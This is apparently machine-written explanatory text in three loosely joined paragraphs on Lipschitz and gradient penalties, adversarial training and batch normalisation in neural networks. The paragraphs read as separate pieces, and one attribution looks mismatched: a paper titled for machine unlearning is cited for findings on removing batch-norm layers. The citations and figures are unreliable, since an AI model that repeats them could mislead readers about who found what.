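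The sum of squares limits the gain in an average direction. Khromov and Singh instead penalised the largest spectral norm over the training inputs, recomputed after every pass through the data. The test loss improved, while the product of the layers' norms hardly changed. A penalty can therefore make the function less sensitive around the data without improving the layer-by-layer guarantee. They consider this penalty to require too much computation to be practical.

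The gradient penalty that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points and protected against attacks only half as well as adversarial training. A penalty at the training images limits the slope there, but the slope can still be steep a short distance away. Adversarial training also tests the output at altered images. Benz and colleagues mention another approach, penalising changes in the gradient around each image, which earlier work found to be about as effective as adversarial training.

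Controls on individual layers have to include the normalisation layers. At inference, a batch normalisation layer has a spectral norm equal to the largest value of |γ|/√(σ² + ε) among its neurons, which can undo a limit on the weights before it. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that removing these layers made networks more robust but noticeably less accurate, and proposed keeping them and limiting γ. Like an enforced Lipschitz bound, limiting γ restricts how much each layer can amplify a change at any input, whereas a Jacobian penalty acts only at the inputs used in training.
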